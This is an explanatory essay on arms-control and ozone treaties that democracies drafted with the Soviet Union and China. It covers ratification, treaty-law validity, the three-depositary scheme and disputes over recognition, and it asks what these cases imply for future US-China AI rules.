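# Arms and safety agreements written jointly by democracies and one-party states, and what they imply for joint AI rules

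## Which agreements are in question, and what would count as rejecting one because of its authors?

In arms-control and environmental treaties, states promise one another in writing to limit weapons or pollution. Democracies have written or revised some of these treaties with one-party states, where a single party holds power, by law or in fact, and voters cannot remove it. From 1963 the United States and Britain drafted several of the most important treaties with the Soviet Union, which was a one-party state until its last years. From 1990 China, a one-party state throughout, helped revise the main treaty on the ozone layer.

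Critics had many reasons to reject these agreements besides who had written them. Some thought the limits too loose, some thought them unfair to smaller countries, and many expected the Soviets to cheat. A person can hold any of those views without caring whether the Soviet government was elected.

The question has become practical because the United States and China have begun talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their leaders agreed in May 2026 to a dialogue between the two governments. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to a channel for AI-related incidents. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary says they agreed in November that humans should always take part in military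 decisions that use AI. The talks have not yet produced a treaty, but if they do, a one-party state will have helped write it.

### The agreements

In the table, a co-author is a government that drafted or negotiated the text, not one that only joined later. The depositary is the government or body that keeps the official text and receives signatures and ratifications.

| Agreement | Signed | Who drafted it | Main one-party co-authors | Depositary |
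|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water) | 1963 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Soviet Union | The same three governments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (no spread of nuclear weapons to further states) | 1968 | United States and Soviet Union, with changes from other states | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, Soviet Union |
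| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Britain (1969 draft); United States and Soviet Union (1971 draft) | Soviet Union and six allies | United States, Britain, Soviet Union |
| SALT I interim agreement (long-range missiles) and Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | United States and Soviet Union | Soviet Union | None; each side kept an original |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987; ended 2019 | United States and Soviet Union | Soviet Union | None; each side kept an original |
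| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that destroy ozone) and its amendments | 1987; amended from 1990 | Many governments, in talks under the UN Environment Programme | Soviet Union (1987); China (from 1990) | UN Secretary-General |

The word "drafted" covers different kinds of work. For the NPT, the American and Soviet co-chairmen of a disarmament committee in Geneva met privately and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) recounts that this shared text had nothing on inspections and no article on disarmament. The two governments worked out both in the following months with allies and with non-aligned states such as Mexico. An official history from the U.S. Department of State (2018) lists amendments from Brazil, Britain, Italy, Nigeria, Romania, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) in the weeks before the joint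 draft of 11 March 1968. Some of the many governments that changed the text were also one-party states, which is why the table gives only the main ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention began with a British text. The Soviet Union wanted the same treaty to ban chemical weapons and dropped that demand only in March 1971, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts. The Soviet copy also carried the names of Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland and Romania, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*.

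In the two-sided treaties, each government had to accept every line, but one side could still concede more than the other. Documents that the National Security Archive (2019) published on the day the INF Treaty expired show that Moscow changed its opening position considerably to meet American demands, and even gave up a missile it had only just deployed.

The Montreal Protocol dates from 1987, but China joined only in 1991, after taking part in the negotiations that produced the London Amendment of 1990. It has since helped to write later amendments as a full party. China co-wrote none of the arms agreements in the table. It never signed the test ban, stayed out of the talks on biological weapons, and joined the NPT only in 1992. The record is awkward to apply to AI because most of the evidence concerns the Soviet Union.

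### How a treaty is made, and where voters come in

The test ban went through all the usual stages, and quickly once it was drafted. Five governments opened talks in a UN subcommittee in May 1955. Eight years of argument followed, much of it over verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Few differences remained when American, British and Soviet negotiators met on 15 July 1963. They initialled the text on 25 July to fix its wording, and the three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the US Senate held long hearings and almost three weeks of floor debate before it consented, by 80 votes to 19, on 24 September. President Kennedy ratified the treaty on 7 October. It entered into force three days later, when the three governments deposited their ratifications with one another.

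A state that signed the treaty still had to ratify it, which means formally accepting it as binding after whatever approval the state's own law requires. A treaty with many parties also needs a set number of ratifications before it enters into force. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), required ratification by the three depositaries and forty other signatories. States that had not signed by then could still accede, and many governments joined these treaties that way without having drafted any of the text.

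Writing a treaty sometimes gave a state lasting power over its text. Under article II of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963), an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all three "Original Parties". When the parties met in January 1991 to consider extending the ban to underground tests, the United States made clear it would block any change. The NPT gives the nuclear-weapon states a similar veto. The Biological Weapons Convention gives no state a veto, and once a majority accepts an amendment, it binds the states that have accepted it. So objecting to Soviet authorship of the test ban would have meant objecting to the Soviet Union's continuing power over the text, while the same objection to the biological treaty could only have been about where the text came from.

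Voters everywhere have little part in drafting agreements. In a democracy they choose the government that negotiates and, in most cases, the legislature that approves the result, but how much influence this gives them varies. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty. The SALT I interim agreement, which was not formally a treaty, went to both houses of Congress instead. Senators can also attach conditions. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* distinguished conditions that change the terms, which need the other side's agreement, from those that bind only the President. Senators can also delay approval. President Nixon submitted the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1972, and the Senate approved it in December 1974. In Britain, by contrast, the government at the time laid a treaty before Parliament for 21 days before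 ratifying it, and Parliament did not routinely vote.

Soviet law had the same stages on paper. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the standing body of the legislature, ratified treaties. Citizens voted for the Supreme Soviet, but for most of the period each ballot carried a single candidate whom the Communist Party had approved. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification. Lower congresses elect the National People's Congress through a process the Communist Party controls. Ratification in either country is a real legal act that other states may rely on, but voters could not have stopped it at any stage.

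A democracy that signs a treaty with a one-party state still follows its own procedure for approving treaties, so its voters have as much say as they would over a treaty with a democracy such as Canada. The one-party state's citizens have no say, but anyone who rejects the treaty on that ground has to explain why their exclusion should weaken a promise that the democracy's own representatives have approved.

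### Two senses of legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. A rule-maker has "normative" legitimacy if it has the right to make rules and to try to secure compliance with them, and "sociological" legitimacy if it is widely believed to have that right. A rule-maker can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, every government might accept a treaty whose authors had no right to impose it.

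The history of treaties can show what senators, ministers and campaigners thought, or at least what they were willing to say, but not whether the Soviet government had the right to make rules. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an illegitimate state has no legitimacy to pass on by consenting, and a philosopher who agrees with them need not change their mind because few people said so in 1963.

Their account also helps sort objections. If a rule-maker is legitimate, people have a reason to comply whether or not they approve of a particular rule, much as someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow even the ones they think are silly. So an objection to a rule's content is not, by itself, an objection to the rule-maker's legitimacy.

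### Five kinds of objection

The examples in this table are invented. The last column gives the change that would, in principle, satisfy the person objecting.

| Objection | Claim | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | The agreement lacks authority because one of its authors does not represent its people | "Nobody elected the Politburo, so nobody owes its treaties any respect." | A representative government on the other side |
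| Recognition | A signatory is not a state, or not the lawful government of one | "We cannot share a treaty with East Germany, because there is no such country." | Diplomatic recognition |
| Power | Strong states wrote rules that favour themselves over weaker ones | "They keep their bombs and forbid us ours." | Equal duties, or an equal part in the drafting |
| Trust | The other side will cheat, whatever its right to sign | "They will sign on Monday and build missiles on Tuesday." | Verification that works |
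| Terms | The content is bad, whoever wrote it | "A test ban that allows tests underground is not worth having." | A different text |

Only the regime objection is strictly about both legitimacy and the type of government. A terms objection would apply to the same text whoever wrote it. For example, China's representative at the UN called the Biological Weapons Convention a "sham" in 1972 because it left out chemical weapons.

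The power objection may well be about legitimacy, since it concerns who gets to make rules for whom, but it does not depend on whether the rule-makers were elected. In 1968, State Department analysts reported Italian unhappiness that the NPT gave non-nuclear states "second-class status", a complaint that applied to Washington as much as to Moscow.

Recognition is a separate question from regime type, though the two are easier to confuse because both concern a government's standing. Until 1979 the United States recognised the authorities in Taiwan as the government of China, although they ruled a one-party state under martial law. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, explains that treaties of the period had three depositaries partly so that states without universal recognition could take part. A state could deal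 with whichever depositary government recognised it. This arrangement would not have met an objection to the Soviet Union as an author, because the Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries.

The hardest distinction to draw is between objecting to a regime and distrusting it. Many people believed that the Soviets would cheat *because* they were communists, or because no free press or opposition could expose them. That argument treats the type of government as evidence of future conduct. An objection to the regime itself would remain even if inspectors could catch every violation, so one way to separate the two is to ask whether the speaker would accept the treaty under those conditions. Someone who would has made an objection about trust, however harshly they condemn dictatorship.

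### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence would be a statement by a legislator, a government or a campaign group that an agreement lacked authority because the Soviet or Chinese government did not represent its people. A vote against a treaty, or a refusal to sign, would count if those responsible gave that reason. Ratification debates and explanations of votes at the UN are good sources because speakers there have to give their reasons. France, for example, abstained in 1971 when the General Assembly endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention by 110 votes to none. Its representative cited weak international controls and a possible loosening of the older ban on chemical weapons, neither of which is an objection to the kind of government that helped write the convention.

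A point of order from May 1988 may be the nearest thing to rejecting an agreement because of its authors that ever reached a formal vote. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, argued that the INF Treaty was invalid because Mikhail Gorbachev had signed it as a Communist Party official and held no government office that authorised him to sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Senators voted 91 to 6 to table the point of order, which defeated it without a direct vote, according to Voteview's database of congressional roll calls (*100th Congress > Senate > Vote 565*).

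This is still not a regime objection. A Soviet minister's signature would have met the complaint, though voters had not chosen the ministers either. Helms disputed which official could bind the Soviet state, so he assumed that some official could. His objection still matters as evidence because he put the gap between party and state before the whole Senate and invited members to act on it. Trust objections won slightly more votes in the same debate. By Voteview's count, ten senators voted to keep under consideration a proposal to hold the treaty back until the President certified that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 test ban. Thirteen voted to do the same for a proposal about the accuracy of Soviet missile reports (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*).

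When a legislature hears an objection and votes it down, that is better evidence than silence, because members knew the argument and could easily have supported it. The evidence is still limited, since a senator might vote to table a motion out of impatience or to save the treaty, without any settled view on what gives a government authority. Open approval is useful too. Senator Edmund Muskie, who plainly knew who had written the joint draft on biological weapons, told the Senate of his "satisfaction" the day after the superpowers presented it, and assumed that most senators shared it (Muskie 1971, *Ban on Biological Weapons*).

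Silence about the regime objection could mean that people considered it and thought it weak, but it could equally mean that nobody thought of it, or that a treaty's opponents held it back because cheating was a better argument. The objection may also be recorded in files that no historian has opened. The National Security Archive's collection on the NPT, for example, rests on what its editors call a relatively narrow search of State Department records. Soviet and Chinese citizens had the strongest claim to make the objection, but they could seldom say in public that their government had no right to sign for them.

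## Does treaty law ask what kind of government signs?

Governments judge whether a treaty is valid mainly by the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a UN conference adopted in May 1969. None of its rules depends on how a government came to power or whether voters can remove it. Article 6 reads in full: "Every State possesses capacity to conclude treaties."

The party to a treaty is the state, and a government only acts on its behalf, so a treaty normally outlives the government that made it. The Russian Federation was no longer a one-party state after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but it continued all of the Soviet Union's treaty rights and obligations, according to the United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999).

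### Who may sign, and what makes a treaty invalid

Article 7 deals with the person who signs. A state names someone to act for it in a document called "full powers". Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need this document, but Gorbachev signed as a party official in 1987, which is why Senator Helms could question his signature. Most other signatories do need one. When the Soviet foreign ministry arranged the signing of the NPT in 1968, it let representatives with only temporary credentials sign, but someone with the correct papers had to replace their signatures later, according to a summary from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. These rules establish that a person represents a state, without requiring that the state's government represent its people.

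Articles 46 to 53 list the grounds on which a state's consent, or the whole treaty, can be invalid. Article 42 allows no other grounds.

| Article | Ground of invalidity |
|---|---|
| 46 | The state broke a fundamental rule of its own law on who may make treaties, and the breach was obvious |
| 47 | Its representative ignored a limit on their authority that the other states knew about |
| 48 | It was mistaken about a fact essential to its consent |
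| 49 | Another negotiating state deceived it |
| 50 | Another negotiating state bribed its representative |
| 51 | Someone coerced its representative |
| 52 | Someone used or threatened unlawful force against the state itself |
| 53 | The treaty conflicts with a "peremptory norm", a rule that no agreement can set aside, such as the ban on genocide |

Article 46 comes closest to addressing a state's domestic government, but it would not have helped an opponent of Soviet treaties. A state can invoke it only to invalidate its own consent, so the United States could not have used it to challenge a defect in Soviet procedure. There was usually no such defect anyway, because a treaty that the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet had ratified complied with Soviet law, however undemocratic that law was.

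Under Article 53, a treaty is void if its provisions conflict with a peremptory norm, and many lawyers count the right of peoples to self-determination among these norms. An agreement to divide up a colony against its people's wishes might therefore be void, but a ban on nuclear tests in the air would not be, even if dictatorships had written all of it, because nothing in it takes self-determination away from anyone.

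The conference did argue at length about a version of the power objection. A group of nineteen states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, wanted article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well as force. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. It produced nothing comparable on treaties with unelected governments. A democratic test would have disqualified many of the governments taking part, so its absence shows little about whether the delegates supported such a test in principle.

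The Convention does not formally govern most of the agreements in this history, because it applies only to treaties that states conclude after it enters into force for them. It first entered into force in 1980, the Soviet Union joined in 1986, and the United States has never ratified it. Governments and courts nevertheless treat most of its rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice, and the custom on this point predates the Convention. In 1923 William Howard Taft, the US Chief Justice, arbitrated a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica over the acts of Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in a coup. Taft held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica because it had controlled the country, even though it had broken the constitution and Britain had never recognised it. The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón has since proposed changing treaty law to take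 account of whether a government represents its people.

### The same question from the Soviet side

Early Soviet lawyers asked whether a workers' state could share any law with capitalist governments. Evgeny Korovin gave the best-known answer in *International Law of the Transitional Period* (1924). He held that a full common law needs common convictions, and that socialist and capitalist states had too few. They could still make treaties on matters where their interests overlapped. Korovin's theory started from the difference between regimes, but it made treaties more important because the two sides had little else to rely on.

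Other Soviet jurists attacked this position in the 1930s, when Moscow was joining the League of Nations and looking for allies, and Korovin retracted it. Grigory Tunkin later supplied the doctrine that lasted. He ran the Soviet foreign ministry's legal department when the test ban was negotiated, and from 1957 to 1966 he also sat on the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted what became the Vienna Convention. He held that rules of international law arise when states agree to them, and that a rule binds those states equally even if they have opposed social systems and quite different reasons for agreeing.

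Tunkin's theory suited a government whose policy was "peaceful coexistence", so it is better evidence of the official Soviet position than of what Soviet lawyers privately believed. It also had an exception for relations among socialist states, where Soviet doctrine added a principle of "socialist internationalism" to ordinary law. Moscow used this principle to defend the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The type of government therefore mattered a good deal to Soviet lawyers inside their own bloc, but it gave them no reason to doubt a treaty with Washington.

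### How the test ban let in governments that others did not recognise

Before any of these rules apply, governments must settle the harder question of what counts as a state and who governs it. Article 6 covers every *state*, but in 1963 governments disagreed about whether East Germany was one and about who governed China. A test ban that left out such places would have had obvious gaps.

*The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (Schwelb, 1964) reports that in July 1960 the United States and Britain proposed opening a future test ban to any other "state or authority" that met certain requirements. The American delegate explained that the phrase would cover any political situation, including regimes that few governments recognised. The Soviet Union rejected the phrase as "reactionary" and contrary to international law, and the Western side dropped "authority" the following April.

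At the Moscow talks in July 1963 the difficulty turned into one about paperwork. Someone had to receive the ratifications, and receiving one from a government might look like recognising it. The treaty's answer was to name all three original parties as depositaries, each with its own copy to sign. In practice it worked like this:

1. A government signed in whichever of the three capitals would receive it, or in more than one.
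2. That depositary informed the other two, as well as the other signatories.
3. Each of the other depositaries could accept the notification or refuse it.
4. A refusal did not cancel what had happened in the first capital. The new signatory had still given its promise to at least one of the original parties.

The third step nearly held up the treaty. On 25 July, the day the negotiators meant to initial the text, the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, sent the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, a letter setting out how unrecognised governments could join. Gromyko replied with a letter refusing any ratification from Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taipei. In *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, Harriman reported telling Gromyko that the letter would make the American position in the Senate "impossible", because Chiang had strong support there. Both men withdrew their letters.

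Gromyko then distinguished between kinds of non-recognition, which bears closely on the regime objection. He said the Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with Franco's Spain or with the dictatorship in Portugal, but accepted that both were existing governments. It did not accept that Chiang's was a government at all. The Soviet Union loathed the Spanish regime on ideological grounds and still had no objection to sharing a treaty with it, but it refused to handle a document that implied Chiang spoke for China.

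Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, saw a legal problem. A full party to the treaty would have a vote on amendments, so the three governments could disagree about who was entitled to vote. He suggested letting an unrecognised government declare itself bound without becoming a party. Gromyko was not interested in that either, and offered an unwritten understanding. Moscow would refuse Taipei's ratification, and if Washington accepted it, Moscow would not comment publicly on whether that was legal. Gromyko volunteered that East Germany would be the same case in reverse. When Harriman asked to describe the arrangement to the Senate without naming anyone, Gromyko agreed to an "x" in place of the name, provided that everyone in the room remembered who "x" was.

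Harriman's team read the terms over the telephone to McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser. The State Department's *Telephone Conversation between Bundy and Kaysen, July 25* sets them out more plainly than the telegram does. An unrecognised regime could deposit with any one depositary, and no government had to accept the notification. If a government refused it, the obligation between that government and the regime would not be "clearly made valid". Bundy also checked that none of this affected recognition. Washington consented, and the texts were on the table at 7:15 that evening, according to Kohler in *Telegram 347 from Moscow, July 26*. Hailsham's question about voting remained open.

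Schwelb's count of where the 105 later signatories went shows how much use they made of the choice.

| Where they signed | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All three capitals | 80 | |
| Washington and London | 6 | Spain, Portugal, South Korea |
| Washington and Moscow | 2 | Somalia, Yemen |
| London and Moscow | 1 | Mongolia |
| Washington only | 13 | "China" (Taipei), South Vietnam, Guatemala |
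| Moscow only | 3 | East Germany; the Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine |

Recognition does not explain every row. Britain recognised both Chad and Gabon, yet they signed only in Washington, and convenience is the likelier reason. But Spain and Portugal avoided Moscow, Mongolia avoided Washington, and the two most disputed governments each signed in only one capital.

### East Germany's signature

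East Germany signed in Moscow within days of the three powers. The following week the Soviet Union sent Britain a list of the governments that had signed there, including East Germany. Britain replied on 16 August that it could not accept the notification on that point because it did not recognise East Germany as a sovereign state, according to a Reuters report in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper (*Test-Ban Signing*, 1963). The United States also refused the notification (Alexy, *Die Beteiligung an multilateralen Konferenzen, Verträgen und internationalen Organisationen*, 1966).

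West Germany needed more reassurance than that, because its government feared that sharing a treaty with East Germany would amount to recognising it. It had the same worry about the non-aggression pact that Moscow was proposing alongside the test ban. Gromyko had told the Western negotiators that recognition was a separate problem from the pact and a matter of form, according to the State Department's *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*. The US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, tried to calm Bonn about the test ban the day before it was initialled. His message, as summarised in a note in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, was that the United States thought it "of highest importance" that East Germany, China, North Korea, North Vietnam and Mongolia should all join, and that joining a multilateral agreement implied no recognition between signatories who did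 not otherwise recognise one another.

Every place on Rusk's list was a one-party state. The American government was asking for more such states to join the treaty because a bomb might one day go off in any of them.

West Germany signed on 19 August, in Moscow among other places, and declared that its signature did not recognise East Germany. The Press' *W. Germany Signs Pact* (1963) describes a ceremony in which the West German envoy had no instructions to speak and several seconds of silence passed before anyone shook hands. According to Alexy, Bonn also denied that East Germany had become its treaty partner, and sent this declaration to every state with which it had diplomatic relations. South Korea and Guatemala made similar declarations in general terms. The United Arab Republic made one about Israel, which was a democracy, so states could evidently use such declarations whatever type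 of government the other state had.

Governments and lawyers disagreed about the legal effect of East Germany's signature. The Swiss government held that signing with one depositary was enough. Schwelb left open whether an accession that some depositaries had refused was valid. Rusk told the Senate that the United States need not accept the notification, but that the East German regime would still have committed itself to the treaty. Georg Schwarzenberger, a professor of international law in London, replied that the depositaries "cannot have it both ways". He argued that if the treaty imposed duties on East Germany, then East Germany was a subject of international law, at least for that purpose. He applied the same reasoning to Moscow's treatment of Taipei.

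Schwarzenberger seems to have been right as a matter of logic, but the arrangement survived because no government had reason to press his argument. East Germany regarded itself as a full party and printed the treaty in its official law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1964). Britain and the United States had East Germany's promise not to test without having to receive its ambassador.

The Western allies refused to recognise East Germany partly because of its type of government. In 1954 they had declared the government in Bonn to be the "only German Government freely and legitimately constituted", and concluded that it alone could speak for Germany. But they recognised Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, none of which held free elections. The lack of free elections counted against East Germany because a second German government did hold them. Both German states entered the UN in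 September 1973, and Britain and the United States had recognised East Germany by the end of 1974, although it was no more democratic than before.

### Why Moscow wanted to be a depositary

Before the three-depositary scheme emerged, Gromyko proposed on 17 July that the Soviet government act as depositary, apparently alone. Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that the reason given was courtesy, since the talks were taking place in Moscow and the Soviet Union was glad to host the signing. Harriman suggested a neutral country instead.

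A Czechoslovak foreign ministry paper written two weeks later, Gregor's *Explanatory Memorandum* (1963), suggests another motive. According to the archive's English summary, the Soviets wanted the role to prevent governments they did not recognise from ratifying, "most notably West Germany and the Republic of China". Onderco's *Czechoslovakia in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament* says the same in nearly identical words, but Onderco also supplied the document to the archive, so the two accounts count as one source.

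The part about Taipei is believable, since Chiang would have had nowhere to send a ratification if Moscow had been the only depositary. Washington also could not have returned East Germany's. The part about West Germany is doubtful, because Moscow had had diplomatic relations with Bonn since 1955 and accepted Bonn's signature in August.

The record of 25 July also suggests that Moscow did not want a veto, because Gromyko turned one down. Harriman proposed that an unrecognised government should become a party only if all three depositaries accepted its papers, and Hailsham pointed out that this would give each of them a veto. Gromyko refused, saying that any written exchange on the subject would indirectly recognise Chiang. The arrangement would also have allowed Washington to use its own veto against East Germany. By then Gromyko seems to have wanted only to make sure that no Soviet official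 ever had to accept Taipei's ratification, rather than to keep Taipei out of the treaty altogether.

### Later treaties, and Taipei's signatures for China

The NPT had the same joint depositary arrangement in 1968. In the Wilson Center's *Note from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1968), the Soviet government told foreign embassies that the treaty could be signed in Moscow, Washington or London. The Biological Weapons Convention used the arrangement again in 1972. The United Nations' *Handbook of Final Clauses* treats joint depositaries as an exception found in certain Cold War treaties.

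The usual alternative was to deposit a treaty with the UN Secretary-General, but many UN treaties were open only to states that belonged to the UN or one of its specialised agencies, or that had accepted the statute of the International Court of Justice. Lawyers called this the "Vienna formula". It meant the Secretary-General did not have to decide which claimants were states, but it excluded those that had not been admitted to any of these bodies. The Vienna Convention, which says that every state may make treaties, used this formula, so East Germany could not sign it in 1969. East Germany joined later and published the text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987).

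Some treaties were open to "all States" without defining the term. Successive Secretaries-General said that they could not apply such a clause alone, because deciding whether a disputed territory was a state was too political for an official. In December 1973 the General Assembly agreed that they should follow the Assembly's practice and ask for its opinion in doubtful cases. With most of the Cold War disputes settled, later arms treaties went back to a single depositary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article XVI* notes that the comprehensive test ban treaty of the 1990s names the Secretary-General, in line with other recent arms treaties.

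Taipei made full use of the three-depositary system, signing the test ban, the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention in Washington, each time in the name of China. Officials and newspapers there had been unenthusiastic about the test ban in 1963. A CIA survey of world reaction found commentators in Taipei and South Vietnam sceptical of *any* agreement with communists, but both governments signed the test ban.

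In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing, and the following year Beijing informed the UN that every treaty Taipei had signed for China since October 1949 was "null and void". It repeated the point when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, each time giving the dates on which "the Taiwan authorities" had signed and ratified. Beijing claimed that China had one government and that Taipei was not it. It did not argue that Taipei was a dictatorship, though it was one for most of this period. This objection applied to Taipei's signatures, not to the treaties, and Beijing joined both treaties itself.

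The test ban is the exception, because Beijing has never joined it. An early list of parties in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Test Ban Treaty* includes both the German Democratic Republic and "China", which can only mean Taipei. Washington moved its recognition to Beijing in 1979 but has continued to regard the authorities on Taiwan as bound by the NPT, and they have said they will observe it. The method that Bundy and Kaysen discussed by telephone in 1963 is still useful. Simentić Popović (2025) describes how Serbia, which does not recognise Kosovo, handles the treaties to which both belong by stating its non-recognition, objecting to Kosovo's accession and approaching the depositaries.

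### Governments that international bodies did shut out

South Africa is the strongest counterexample to the pattern so far. On 30 September 1974 the UN General Assembly rejected its delegation's credentials. A month later Britain, France and the United States vetoed a Security Council proposal to expel the country from the UN. On 12 November the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that the delegation could not take part in the session, and the Assembly upheld the ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

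Credentials are normally a formality. The Assembly's rules require only that the head of state, head of government or foreign minister issue them, and in 1970 the UN's chief lawyer advised that the Assembly could not properly suspend a member by rejecting its credentials. The majority argued that a government which denied the vote to most of its people because of their race did not represent South Africa. This argument comes very close to the regime objection, but the majority also objected to South Africa's conduct, chiefly apartheid itself and the occupation of Namibia.

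The way the exclusion ended helps somewhat to separate the two. South Africa's parliament repealed the main apartheid statutes in 1991, but a South African delegation took its seat again only in June 1994, two months after the first election in which every adult could vote. The test for a regime objection is what would remove it, and by that test representation seems to have been a large part of the complaint. But many of the governments that voted to exclude South Africa had never faced a contested election. They objected to minority rule by race, and few of them would have accepted a general rule that an unelected government cannot speak for its country.

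The IAEA took similar steps against South Africa. The agency's Board of Governors reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and South Africa had long held the one for Africa. In 1977 the board gave that seat to Egypt. In 1979 the agency's General Conference, meeting in New Delhi, rejected the South African delegation's credentials. Apartheid was again the main ground, but South Africa's nuclear conduct also mattered, since it was running a uranium enrichment plant that it would not open to inspectors. South Africa remained a member of the agency throughout.

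None of this affected South Africa's power to make treaties. It had joined the test ban in 1963, depositing its papers in Washington and London. It ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, a year after the General Assembly shut it out, and joined the NPT in July 1991, almost three years before the election. Many of the governments that would not sit with South Africa in the Assembly had spent years demanding that it sign the NPT. They evidently saw no conflict between denying it a say in an international body and holding it to a treaty.

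Rhodesia's white-minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, and the Security Council called on all states not to recognise it. A footnote in *The Depositary of International Treaties* (1967) records that in June 1966 the governing council of the International Telecommunication Union told its secretary-general to refuse any ratification from the "existing illegal regime in Rhodesia". The formal ground was lack of recognition, but states withheld recognition largely because a small minority ruled. Unlike East Germany, Rhodesia found no major power willing to receive its signature. This is the clearest case in which the type of government kept a territory out of treaties, but it did not change article 6's rule about states, because Rhodesia was excluded on the ground that it was not a state.

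Disputes at the Conference on Disarmament, the body in Geneva where governments negotiate arms treaties, have been milder. Its 65 members each take the chair for four weeks in alphabetical order, regardless of what other members think of them. Canada boycotted the conference when North Korea presided in 2011, arguing that a country spreading nuclear and missile technology could not credibly lead a disarmament body. When North Korea's turn came again in 2022, a group of mostly Western governments protested about its weapons programmes. In 2018 the American ambassador, Robert Wood, protested when Syria took over, citing the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons. These objections were to the two governments' conduct, and several other dictatorships had taken the chair without any protest.

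Wood went further in May 2019, when the chair passed to Venezuela. He walked out and told reporters that nothing the conference decided under an illegitimate regime would have any legitimacy. This is about as close as anyone has come to making the regime objection in an arms-control forum. Washington had by then stopped recognising Nicolás Maduro as president, because it regarded his 2018 re-election as fraudulent, and recognised an opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, instead. Wood's formal complaint was therefore about recognition, but it rested on a complaint about elections, much like the Western position on East Germany. The United States made no such protest when China, which holds no national elections, took its turns in the chair.

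## Did Americans reject US–Soviet arms treaties because a communist state co-wrote them?

Rejecting an arms treaty can have serious consequences for a government, while objecting to who chairs a conference has almost none. The US Senate voted on arms treaties with the Soviet Union in 1963, 1972 and 1988, and spent much of 1979 on SALT II, which never came to a vote. Opponents attacked all of these agreements, often bitterly, but they mostly argued that the Soviets would cheat or that the terms were bad. Hardly any argued that an unelected government had no business writing rules for Americans.

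### The test ban

Inspection dominated the test ban talks. American military leaders and weapons scientists feared that the Soviet Union would test in secret and pull ahead. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled the military arguing that the Soviets could test behind the moon. Experts who met in 1958 thought that a network of monitoring stations could police a complete ban, but the two governments never agreed on inspections inside the Soviet Union. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would allow two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted more. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew that offer because he thought inspectors would spy and did not trust American assurances that they wouldn't.

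The negotiators avoided the need for inspectors by leaving out underground tests, since each side could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from a distance. The United States and Britain had proposed such a ban in August 1962, and their draft described the prohibited explosions in substantially the same language as the final treaty (Bechhoefer 1973, *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect*). The Soviet Union had to agree to every line, but the central rule came from a Western text, so Americans who disliked the idea of Soviet authorship had little Soviet wording to object to.

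In the Senate hearings that August, the most damaging testimony was about weapons. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, said that the ban would stop the United States from learning what it needed to know to build missile defences. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, also opposed it. A subcommittee under Senator John Stennis reported that the treaty would put the United States at a military disadvantage. These were objections to the treaty's terms, and Kennedy answered some of them with promises about American policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave grudging support in return for an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, as Kimball and Boese describe.

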